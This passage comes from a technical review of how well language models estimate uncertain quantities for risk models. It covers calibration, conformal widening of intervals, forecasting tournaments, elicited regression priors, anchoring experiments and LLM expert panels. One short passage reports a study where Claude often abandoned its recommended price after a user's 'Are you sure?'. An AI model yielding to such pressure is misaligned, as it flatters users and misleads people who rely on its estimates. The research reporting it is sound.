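Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they generate before answering. In Hobor and colleagues' results, pooled over all models, more reasoning reduced neither the errors nor the shortfall in coverage. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, as its median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium. Some other differences were artefacts. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its allowance before answering most questions, and the 11% it did answer were easier than average.

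Qin and Andriushchenko found modest gains from extra reasoning. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, about a third of the way to 90%, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

The evidence on web search is more divided. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, with four models and 25 questions per dataset, answers with search were closer to the truth than answers without it only 40% of the time. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at that setting, seemed to improve, but the difference could be due to chance. In *QuantSightBench*, access to the news archive generally improved coverage, mostly for weaker models.

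The type of question probably explains this. News articles often report an earlier value of the number a forecaster needs. A search for an unpublished average turns up figures for similar groups, and a model that adopts one of them can end up with a less accurate estimate than it started with. Questions about uplift are more like the second case. Much has been written about AI and ransomware, but no article reports what share of attempts would come from high-capability attackers after a release that has not happened.

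### Hard questions and newer models

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues gave eleven models questions ranging from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. The models' average confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

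Michael and colleagues told the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death. They varied only the difficulty, by asking for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34% when the true probability was about 10%. For 20 years, it was 81% when the true probability was 92%. Reasoning models did much better than the others. Their average confidence was within a percentage point of the truth, although they may have seen the life tables in training. Most questions that call for elicitation are hard, and overconfidence is greatest on hard questions.

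All these models predate the summer of 2026. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) recorded how confident newer models were in their answers to questions about satellite images, and several look underconfident. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 37% of its answers a confidence below 0.7, yet 79% of those were right. GPT-6 Astra was right on 99% of the answers it rated at 0.9 or higher. The older Gemini 3 Flash rated 89% of its answers at 0.9 or higher, but only 85% of those were right. Opus 5.5's intervals could still be too narrow, because confidence in a single answer is a different measure from the width of an interval. But the results are a reason not to apply a correction measured on last year's models to this year's.

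### Widening the intervals after the fact

If a model's intervals are too narrow by a consistent factor, an analyst can measure the factor and correct for it. Split conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. The version that Hobor and colleagues used, for 95% intervals, works as follows:

1. The analyst collects *n* calibration questions with known answers and gets a best guess and an interval from the model for each.
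2. For each question, the analyst divides the distance between the best guess and the true value by the width of the stated interval. A score of 2 means that the guess missed by twice the interval's width.
3. The analyst sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new question, the corrected interval runs from the best guess minus *q* widths to the best guess plus *q* widths.

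The guarantee holds if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 questions is equally probable. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so the probability that it is no larger than *q* is at least 95%.

A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration questions, because with fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list. Hobor and colleagues recommend 15 or more, but the largest of 15 scores guarantees only 93.75%. Their groups had at most 30 calibration questions, so *q* was the largest score.

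After the correction, coverage in their study came close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset, but the intervals were much wider. Typical values of *q* were between 2 and 5, which they describe as widening the intervals two to five times. The corrected interval extends *q* times the original width in each direction, so it is actually four to ten times as wide.

Suppose the language model in the ransomware example gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.44 around its 0.4. The projected increase in losses then ranges from $1.08 million to $1.62 million, which is entirely above the $1 million limit, so the system is not released. Correcting the interval with *q* = 2 widens it to 0.24 to 0.56. The increase then ranges from $0.27 million to $2.43 million, which falls on both sides of the limit, so the corrected interval no longer determines whether to release the system.

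The weak point of this calibration is its assumption that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested violations of this assumption using simulated predictions and 500 calibration cases. Nominal 90% intervals covered 90.2% of new cases that were like the calibration cases, but coverage fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and then 55.0% as the new cases became less similar. Giving more weight to the calibration cases most like the new ones restored coverage to about 91%, but for the least similar new cases, the 500 calibration cases carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones.

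That remedy requires knowing how the new cases differ and having some calibration cases that resemble them. An analyst who calibrates on smoking rates and salaries has neither when the question is about criminals using an AI system that is not yet available. Hobor and colleagues computed a separate *q* for each dataset, and a value measured on salaries isn't guaranteed to work even for health. Analysts elicit a quantity when they lack data on it, and that lack also makes it hard to find similar questions for calibration. Even when the questions are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over many questions, so it doesn't apply to the one estimate on which a decision depends.

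### Forecasts of real events

A model can't have memorized events that haven't happened yet, so forecasting tournaments are the cleanest test of whether it can estimate something new. Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, 0.017 points ahead of the best language models on its benchmark, ForecastBench. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts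 dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem because a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The AI team's score is zero if the two teams do equally well and negative if the AI team does worse. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, 2026, reports a score of −0.26 in the latest round, a difference well within chance. On the spring round's 21 numeric questions, where forecasters submit whole distributions, the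 AI team was ahead by 3.47, although Metaculus warns against reading much into so few questions.

Most of the leading entries are specialised systems that search for news and combine several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems. An analyst who asks a chatbot is therefore not using the forecaster that matched the professionals.

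A forecaster can also have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for events that happen 10% of the time, and 99% for events that happen 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.098, and the correct probabilities would improve it only to 0.090. In a risk model, though, replacing 1% with 10% multiplies the expected loss by ten.

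Tournament questions also differ from the ones a risk model needs answered. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another, among the tasks where nobody yet knows how well AI systems' skill holds up. One such forecast is the share of ransomware attempts that would come from high-capability attackers if a given AI system were released. Nobody can score that forecast if the developer never releases the system.

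## Experiments using elicited priors in small-sample regression

A badly calibrated prior can still be useful if it improves the estimate an analyst gets after adding data. Researchers have tested this mostly in regression. They fit the same regression to a small number of cases, once with a language model's priors on the coefficients and once with another prior, and compare how well the two fits predict new cases.

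### When a prior helps

Coefficients estimated from few cases are noisy. A prior reduces the noise by pulling each coefficient towards the prior's centre, but it adds bias if the centre is wrong. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) works out this trade-off exactly for standardized features that are uncorrelated with each other.

Let the noise variance be 1. With *n* cases, the data alone estimate a coefficient with variance 1/*n*. Suppose that the prior is a normal curve with variance *t*, and that its centre is a distance *d* from the true coefficient. The posterior mean puts a weight of 1/(1 + *nt*) on the prior's centre and the rest on the data's estimate, so its mean squared error is

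(*d*² + *nt*²) / (1 + *nt*)².

The *d*² comes from the bias and the *nt*² from the remaining noise. A flat prior, which favours no value over any other, gives an error of 1/*n*. The elicited prior does at least as well when *n*(*d*² − 2*t*) ≤ 1, which holds at every sample size if *d*² is at most 2*t*, and otherwise up to *n* = 1/(*d*² − 2*t*) cases.

If the centre is off by 0.5 and the variance is 0.1, the prior helps in samples of up to 1/(0.25 − 0.20) = 20 cases. If an overconfident language model gives a variance of 0.04 around the same centre, the prior helps only up to 1/(0.25 − 0.08) ≈ 6 cases. At ten cases, the mean squared error is 0.100 with a flat prior, 0.088 with the wider elicited prior and 0.136 with the narrower one. More generally, a prior does no harm on average if its centre is within about 1.4 of its own standard deviations of the truth. A normal, calibrated prior would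 meet this condition 84% of the time.

An analyst can't apply this rule in advance, because *d* is unknown. A flat prior is also a weak baseline, because the zero-centred priors that statisticians often use reduce noise without any knowledge of the subject. If an elicited prior and a zero-centred prior are equally wide, the elicited one is better only when its centre is closer to the true coefficient than zero is.

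### Comparisons with weak alternatives

AutoElicit (Capstick and colleagues) compared elicited priors with a standard normal prior on every coefficient, using one synthetic dataset and five medical ones, with up to 50 training cases. The most convincing results come from the team's private data on urinary tract infections, which cover 371 labelled days from 78 people and could not have been in any model's training data. On these data, priors from all three language models tested gave higher accuracy than the standard normal prior at every training size. The elicited priors matched the standard normal prior's best accuracy after about 15 labelled days, 220 days earlier in the study than the standard normal prior reached it.

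It is unclear how much of that gain came from the language models' knowledge. A standard deviation of 1 is wide for standardized features, so many narrower priors around zero would also have reduced the noise. Zou and Liu tested this on a public diabetes dataset that Capstick and colleagues also used. With 20 training cases, the root mean squared error (the typical size of a prediction error) was 0.972 with the standard prior and 0.846 with priors from Claude Opus 4.7, a 13% improvement. The error was 0.852 with a zero-centred prior whose width was estimated from the same 20 cases, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without a language model.

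Too much data can also hide a real gain from priors. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton et al., 2025) tested priors from Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o-mini in two regressions, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete. The priors did not significantly improve predictions in either. For heart disease, the Brier score was 0.1753 without priors and 0.1737 with the best ones. But each fit used about 240 patients, which Riegler and colleagues acknowledge is enough data to outweigh most priors.

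The results on the priors themselves are more informative. The models gave the right sign for every association, but their priors often had the wrong width. Each model proposed a narrower and a wider set of priors and put 60% to 65% confidence in the narrower one. Claude's and Gemini's narrower sets agreed less well with the heart data than their wider sets did. ChatGPT and Gemini also centred their wider priors on zero, so those priors left out the signs the models had correctly identified.

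*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) compared elicited priors with several other sources. The elicited priors for correlations in psychology had little in common with those of six psychologists. For December weather in 25 cities, predictions from just two observations, the minimum needed to estimate spread, were often better than those from the elicited prior. In the paper's one regression, on teachers' job satisfaction, GPT-4o's priors reduced the root mean squared error only from 2.337 to 2.327, but they moved the coefficient for teacher induction from 0.74 to 0.62 and made its interval about 30% narrower. Such a change barely affects prediction error, which can't show whether the new coefficient is closer to the truth.

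### An audit with stronger baselines

Zou and Liu drew a small training set at random, fitted the regression to it with each prior, and measured the errors on other cases. They repeated this 100 times for each dataset and sample size. Every prior was tested on the same 100 splits, so none could benefit from a luckier draw of training cases. The table shows results with 20 training cases, comparing the elicited prior with whichever zero-centred prior did best. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, supplied the New York priors, and Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the others.

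| Data | Error, best zero-centred prior | Error, elicited prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California house prices, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California house prices, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Only the New York result is a clear gain, and it shrank to 2.2% with 50 training cases and disappeared with 100. The increase in error on the real California data comes from a few extreme test cases. Without the cases far outside the range of the training data, the elicited prior had the lowest error, 0.686 against 0.705 for the best alternative. This is only partly reassuring, because analysts often need a risk model for such extreme cases.

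Zou and Liu also ran a wider test on 18 public problems, which they selected using a rule written before they looked at any candidate datasets. This test used only Flash-Lite's priors and 40 splits per problem. With 20 training cases, the elicited prior clearly reduced the error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. The difference was small on eight problems, and the prior increased the error on the other four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were simulated datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated.

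The comparison is slightly unfair to the elicited priors, because it uses whichever zero-centred prior turned out best. The result depends heavily on this choice. On 14 of the 18 problems, the same elicited priors had lower error than the standard prior that Capstick and colleagues used.

### Memorized data or general knowledge

Many public datasets are decades old, and their coefficients appear in many tutorials, so a language model may have seen them in training. Zou and Liu therefore repeated each request with the features renamed "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned the standard prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, every time. This suggests that the benefit depends on the names, but the model could be using them either to recall the dataset or to apply general knowledge of the subject.

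Flash-Lite cannot have memorized the rows in the New York data, which cover 1,434 house sales between May 20 and June 30, 2026, long after its training data end. The elicited prior helped more on these data than on any of the older benchmarks. Flash-Lite may still have learned from earlier sales that larger houses cost more, and no test on house prices can exclude that.

Zou and Liu also created three problems from known formulas, such as the one for the pressure drop in a pipe, and described the setting without giving the formula. Flash-Lite gave every relevant feature the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. Its priors still reduced the error on two of the three problems, by 5.4% and 7.2%. A prior mean with the right sign is closer to the true coefficient than zero is, as long as it is less than twice that coefficient in size, so a rough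 guess at the size is often good enough.

### A feature's effect alone and with the others held fixed

In a regression with several features, a coefficient measures the difference one feature makes while the others stay the same. A feature's slope in a regression with no other features also includes part of the effect of everything correlated with it. For two standardized features with coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ and correlation *r*, the slope of the first feature alone is *b*₁ + *rb*₂.

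Suppose a formula predicts how much ransomware victims pay from whether they have tested their backups and how much they spend on security. The coefficients are −0.1 for backups and −0.5 for spending, and the correlation between the two features is 0.6. The slope for backups alone is −0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.4, because companies that test their backups also tend to spend more. A language model that has learned from news reports that companies with tested backups pay much less might centre its prior on −0.4. That is 0.3 from the true coefficient, while a prior centred on zero would be only 0.1 away.

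Language models do seem to make this mistake. On the diabetes data, the elicited centres had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with the features' separate slopes, but only 0.44 to 0.61 with the coefficients. On the partly simulated California data, the confusion accounted for about 97% of the squared error in the centres. The wording of a request can encourage the mistake, and one of AutoElicit's prompts asked for priors "Based on the correlation between each feature and target". But on the California data, Flash-Lite's answers followed the separate slopes even when Zou and Liu gave it the correlations among the features and explicitly asked for effects with the others held fixed. They also tried converting the elicited centres into coefficients mathematically, but this made predictions worse on all four benchmarks, probably because the conversion magnifies small errors when features are strongly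 correlated.

In the journal version of their study, Riegler and colleagues report that Claude centred its prior for the effect of sex on heart disease at about 0.7, the logarithm of 2, on the grounds that men typically have twice the risk of women. The twofold figure compares men and women in general, whereas the coefficient compares men and women with the same age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements. The coefficient estimated from the data was well above 0.7.

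### Estimating the prior's width from the data

Because stated widths are unreliable, Zou and Liu also tried keeping the elicited centres and estimating a single width for all of them from the data. In the simple case with uncorrelated features, let *D* be the average squared distance between the elicited centres and the coefficients estimated from the data alone. Noise alone would make *D* about 1/*n*, so the estimated variance of the prior is *D* − 1/*n*, or zero if that is negative. With 20 cases and *D* = 0.25, the variance is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, and the posterior mean puts 80% of its weight on the data. If *D* is 0.05 or less, the variance is zero and the analyst adopts the elicited centres.

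To test how well this limits the damage from a bad prior, Zou and Liu drew coefficients at random, so that no knowledge of the subject could help. They measured errors by log-loss, which is higher when a forecast gave less probability to what happened. With 20 cases, Claude Opus 4.7's priors had a log-loss 0.095 higher than the standard prior's. Estimating the width from the data cut the excess to 0.023. On an external dataset about air quality, the same change reduced the harm from 17.5% to 4.3%. It also raised errors modestly, by 0.5% to 2.5%, on the three benchmarks where the elicited priors had helped.

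The method protects predictions better than it estimates uncertainty. With 20 cases, its 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset, while those from the standard prior contained 90% to 94%. A likely cause is that the method treats the estimated width as known, although 20 cases can't determine it precisely.

### Mixtures and accept-or-reject rules

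An analyst could instead check the elicited prior against the data and then either use it or drop it. The rule that Zou and Liu tested accepts the prior if its centres are no farther from the coefficients estimated with the standard prior than zero is. On the air quality data, the rule accepted a harmful prior in every split, because the true coefficients were large and that made the test easy to pass. In nearly every split of a simulated medical dataset, it rejected a prior that would have reduced error by 13% relative to the standard prior.

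A mixture prior avoids the all-or-nothing choice. It gives some weight *w* to the elicited prior and the rest to a vague one, and Bayes' rule updates the weight according to how well each predicted the data:

new weight = *wE* / (*wE* + (1 − *w*)*V*),

where *E* and *V* are the probabilities of the observed data under the elicited and the vague prior.

In the ransomware model, suppose the analyst gives equal weight to the language model's overconfident Beta(40, 60) prior and to a flat Beta(1, 1). High-capability attackers made five of the 20 traced attempts. This result has probability 0.081 under the elicited prior and 0.048 under the flat one, so the weight on the elicited prior rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The estimated share of attempts by high-capability attackers is then 0.63 × 0.375 + 0.37 × 0.273 ≈ 0.337, compared with 0.375 from the elicited prior alone. The projected increase in losses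 falls from $1.18 million to about $0.93 million, which is below the $1 million limit.

Mixtures are safer than accept-or-reject rules because they average two estimates when the evidence is unclear, and the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the two squared errors. An accept-or-reject rule has the full error of the worse estimate whenever it chooses wrongly. Across the 40 combinations of external dataset and sample size, the mixture's error was at most 7.5% above that of the best policy tested, compared with 13.9% for the accept-or-reject rule. With random coefficients, 20 to 50 cases were too few to discredit the elicited prior, which kept a weight of about 0.54, but the mixture's excess log-loss was still only 0.010.

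### Quantities without outcome data

All these safeguards compare the prior with outcomes, and there are no outcomes yet for the share of high-capability attackers after a release. With no cases, the posterior equals the prior, and its squared error is *d*² regardless of the variance elicited from the language model. The analyst has no data for estimating the prior's width, and a mixture keeps the weights the analyst chose at the start.

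For quantities with no data, the crossover rule doesn't help either. At *n* = 0 a flat prior gives no usable estimate, so the rule favours every elicited prior, however wrong. A more useful test compares the elicited prior with another source of estimates, such as a panel of experts.

Success on the regression benchmarks is also weak evidence about uplift. Those datasets contain measured outcomes, and people have written about house prices, diabetes and concrete for decades, so a language model can learn at least the signs of the effects from that literature. No comparable literature exists for an unreleased AI system. An analyst also can't count on noticing a bad prior. On two of the four external problems where the elicited prior did serious harm, the accept-or-reject rule accepted it in most splits, even with 20 outcomes to check it.

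## Experiments that change the wording, the anchor or the format of the question

Even without a known outcome, an analyst can test an estimate by asking the language model for it in two ways that should give the same answer. If the answers differ, the estimate depends partly on how the question was asked.

### Measuring the pull of an anchor

The usual experiment puts a high number in one copy of a question and a low number in another. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two estimates with the gap between the two anchors:

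index = ln(*E*₁/*E*₂) / ln(*A*₁/*A*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the high and low anchors, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the estimates that follow them. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates changed in full proportion to them. Logarithms make a doubling count the same for small and large quantities. An older version of the index uses plain differences, which gives the 36% for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

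Suppose an analyst mentions that a random number generator has produced 0.6, then asks a language model for the share of high-capability attackers after release. The model's answer is 0.44. In a separate conversation, the random number is 0.2 and the answer is 0.32. The index is ln(0.44/0.32) / ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.318/1.099, or about 0.29. The projected increase in losses is $1.62 million with the first answer and $0.81 million with the second, so the random number determines whether the system stays under the $1 million limit.

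### Irrelevant numbers

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured anchoring by computing the probability that six small open models gave to every reply from 0% to 100%, instead of collecting written answers. The questions, such as what percentage of UN members are in Asia, were modelled on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised the expected answer by about 7 points, compared with 20 in the original experiment on people. The comparison is loose because the study used only five questions and all six models date from early 2024 or before. The anchor shifted the whole distribution of possible replies, so an analyst can't remove the effect by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers.

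Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the anchoring effect inside four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They began each of 100 multiple-choice questions with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on a number, which served as the anchor. A control version had a string of Xs in place of the number. Answers moved towards the anchor in all four models, by up to 20% of the range of options.

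They then ran the control version again, but kept only selected internal signals and replaced the rest with those from the anchored run. Keeping a limited set of connections between components recovered most of the difference between the two runs, while keeping whole components recovered much less. High and low anchors acted through nearly the same connections. Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, so a repair designed for one version of a model may not work on the next.

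Larger models are less susceptible to anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 questions and counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large. The share of anchored questions was 61% for the smallest model, 27% for GPT-4o and 22% for Qwen3-235B with reasoning on. For Qwen3, the share was only 5% when the anchor was obviously irrelevant, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. It was 33% when the model first had to say whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, a comparison that could suggest the anchor is a plausible answer.

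Huang and colleagues put the typical human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6, using plain differences. On the higher-or-lower questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.34 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.28. Both model averages are somewhat inflated because they count shifts away from the anchor as shifts towards it.

The effect of an anchor also depends on the task. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found human-like anchoring in simulated price negotiations. In another pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while three other models gave the same answer in every run. Forty identical replies to one scenario amount to a single observation, so those three results are weak evidence of how the models would answer other questions.

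### The same number from a better source

An estimate should ignore a slot machine, but it should take account of an insurer's report. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated the two cases in a preregistered study by using the same numbers for both. Each of 50 factual questions had a high anchor, 1.5 times the true value, and a low one, the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random number generator or to a "reliable reference source". (AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark that Jhang cites, makes a similar separation.)

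The table gives each model's index, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second column shows how often the model answered correctly without an anchor in a pilot on ten other questions.

| Model | Answers already known | Index, random number | Index, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
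| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

Random numbers had almost no effect on the first four configurations, much less than in studies of people, but those models knew most of the answers, and a person who knows that there are 50 US states wouldn't be swayed by a random number either. For the two models that knew less, the intervals are too wide to show whether the numbers had an effect. The anchors differ only by a factor of 2.25, so two replies that happen to differ by 20% already produce an index of 0.22.

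Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were susceptible when they were not, whether or not their answers were accurate. A model has little reason to be confident about uplift, so the near-zero indices are weak evidence that a random number would not change an uplift estimate.

The results for the reliable source matter more for risk models. The source was always wrong, yet the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 moved almost half as much as the anchors did. If Sonnet had ignored the source on the 70% of questions it could already answer, its index on the rest would have to be about 1.6, well above the 1 that means fully adopting the source's number, so it more likely abandoned some correct answers. This calculation is rough because the 70% comes from a different and very small set of questions.

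An expert's opinion had an even clearer effect. In another of Jhang's experiments, models estimated the probability that one of two everyday options was better for someone. Randomly labelling an option as the default changed the estimate by less than two points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. The estimate changed by 50 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53 for Sonnet depending on which option was recommended by an adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. If an analyst includes a colleague's view in the prompt, the model's estimate may therefore largely reflect that view.

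### Baselines in a risk worksheet

Most of the numbers that risk worksheets supply are informative, such as the historical rates in Murray and colleagues' method. Estimates should respond to these numbers, so the analyst needs to know what anchoring index is appropriate rather than aim for zero.

If the baseline is a second estimate of the same quantity, the right index depends on how accurate the baseline is relative to the model's unaided estimate. Let *v* be the error variance of the unaided estimate and *u* that of the baseline, both on the log scale, with independent errors. The most accurate combination gives the baseline a weight of *v*/(*v* + *u*), and the index should equal this weight. It should be 0.5 if the two estimates are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the baseline's typical error is half that of the unaided estimate.

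This formula doesn't apply to the pre-release share of high-capability attackers, because that is a different quantity from the post-release share. Suppose the language model gives a post-release share of 0.4 when the worksheet lists a pre-release share of 0.2, and the analyst then uses better logs to revise that baseline to 0.3. If the AI system doubles the share from any baseline, the new answer should be 0.6, which corresponds to an index of 1 and a projected increase in losses of $2.03 million. If the system's abilities alone determine the final share, the answer should stay at 0.4, which corresponds to an index of 0 and an increase of $0.68 million. An index of 0.5 corresponds to an answer of 0.49 and an increase of $1.28 million. The analyst should decide which theory is right before eliciting any answers, then vary the baseline and check that the answers change as that theory predicts.

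The worksheet should also leave out any data that will later be used to update the prior. If it includes the fact that high-capability attackers made five of the 20 traced attempts, the elicited prior may already be shifted towards 0.25, and updating on those attempts would then count them twice.

### Asking for several estimates at once

Averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy. Jhang used a similar method with language models, asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and taking the weighted mean. The only formal test of whether this format affects anchoring used Sonnet 5.5 and found no significant difference.

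A separate preregistered experiment tested whether such formats reduce error. It used four other models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6) and word problems with exact answers. Some problems required Bayes' rule, and others asked for the combined success rate of two groups, with each group's record given as either successes or failures. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Format | Error, Bayes problems | Error, combined rates | Gap between success and failure wordings |
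|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic in steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights increased both errors and the wording gap, by 2 to 4 points each. The request evidently changed the estimates the models produced. The averaging was not the cause, because the weighted and plain means of the same replies differed by less than 0.1 points. The weighted format did worse than a single estimate on the Bayes problems and better on the combined rates, but most of that improvement came from Gemma 4.

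Step-by-step arithmetic nearly eliminated the errors because the problems contained every number needed. An analyst can't calculate the share of high-capability attackers by arithmetic alone, but can still elicit the inputs to a calculation and do the calculation separately.

Two smaller results are relevant to filling in a probability table. For three mutually exclusive options, the average error was 8.7 points when the probabilities had to add up to 100%, and 7.4 points when they were instead rescaled afterwards. Jhang also replaced the scale from 0 to 100 with scales ending at 13 or 15. On problems that gave percentages, the share of replies that repeated a number from the question fell from 31% to between 1% and 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points, so less visible copying is not a sign of better estimates.

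### Which human remedies carry over

Psychologists have reduced anchoring in people by asking them to "consider the opposite", which means thinking of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. The evidence on whether this works for language models is indirect. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning helped more than the other remedies they tried, but none eliminated anchoring. They suggest adding information that balances the anchor. Jhang cites an experiment by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

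Such instructions may work better on newer models, at least in a related task. Jhang revealed how an everyday situation had turned out and asked how probable that outcome had been beforehand. Without an instruction to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about 46 points above its original forecasts; with one, they were 2 points below.

Jhang tested roughly the reverse of SHELF's extremes-first order by asking for a single best estimate first and then a list of candidates. In a pilot on four problems, putting the best estimate first and sorting the list cut GPT-4o-mini's error from 19 to 7 points. In the larger preregistered test on the four other models, putting the best estimate first changed the error by only −0.2 points (interval −1.6 to 1.4). Jhang didn't ask for quantiles in either test, so the results don't settle whether SHELF's order helps.

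The reasoning behind that order is also less certain for people than it once seemed. If people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four studies with 898 people that did not confirm this prediction. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies where people used a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number.

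The easiest remedy is to start a new conversation for every question, since a language model then has no record of the previous question, while a human expert would remember it. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that a single follow-up of "Are you sure?" often made Claude drop its recommended price for one the user had suggested, even an implausible one. ChatGPT's recommendations changed less. A new conversation removes the pressure of such follow-ups and any earlier numbers, but not the numbers in the question itself.

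However, asking for related probabilities in separate conversations can make them inconsistent. Jhang asked for the probability that one statement about a person was true and the probability that it and a second statement were both true. The joint probability can't be higher than the single one, but in separate conversations Qwen3-8B put it 13 points higher on average, and gpt-oss-120b put it 10 points higher. When both questions were in the same prompt, the joint probability was lower. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 ordered the two probabilities correctly on average in both setups. With weaker models, an analyst should therefore get related probabilities in one reply and start a new conversation for the next group.

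## Language-model panels compared with human expert panels

The SHELF, Delphi and IDEA protocols rely on several experts who compare reasons and revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran such a protocol with language models in every role. They tested the results against known quantities and three studies of human experts.

### The protocol

Five panelists run on the same language model, each with a persona that tells it to answer as a particular kind of expert. The security panel has a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each panelist receives the question and a briefing, and replies with a best guess, a plausible range and written reasons. A language model acting as mediator returns an anonymous summary, as in Delphi, and the panelists then revise their answers. The final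 estimate is the mean or median of the revised best guesses. For quantile questions, it is the equally weighted combination of the panelists' distributions.

The protocol is cheap. Repeating a human study of malware took GPT-5.1 five minutes and cost $1.69.

Lorenz and Fritz had no true values for the quantities in a risk model, so they set two tests that any reliable estimator should pass. It should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it receives relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts and sound reasoning only as supporting evidence.

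### Predicting benchmark scores

The known answers came from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which record the share of hacking tasks that each AI agent completed. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and a short description of each agent. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for GPT-5.1 and the second for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

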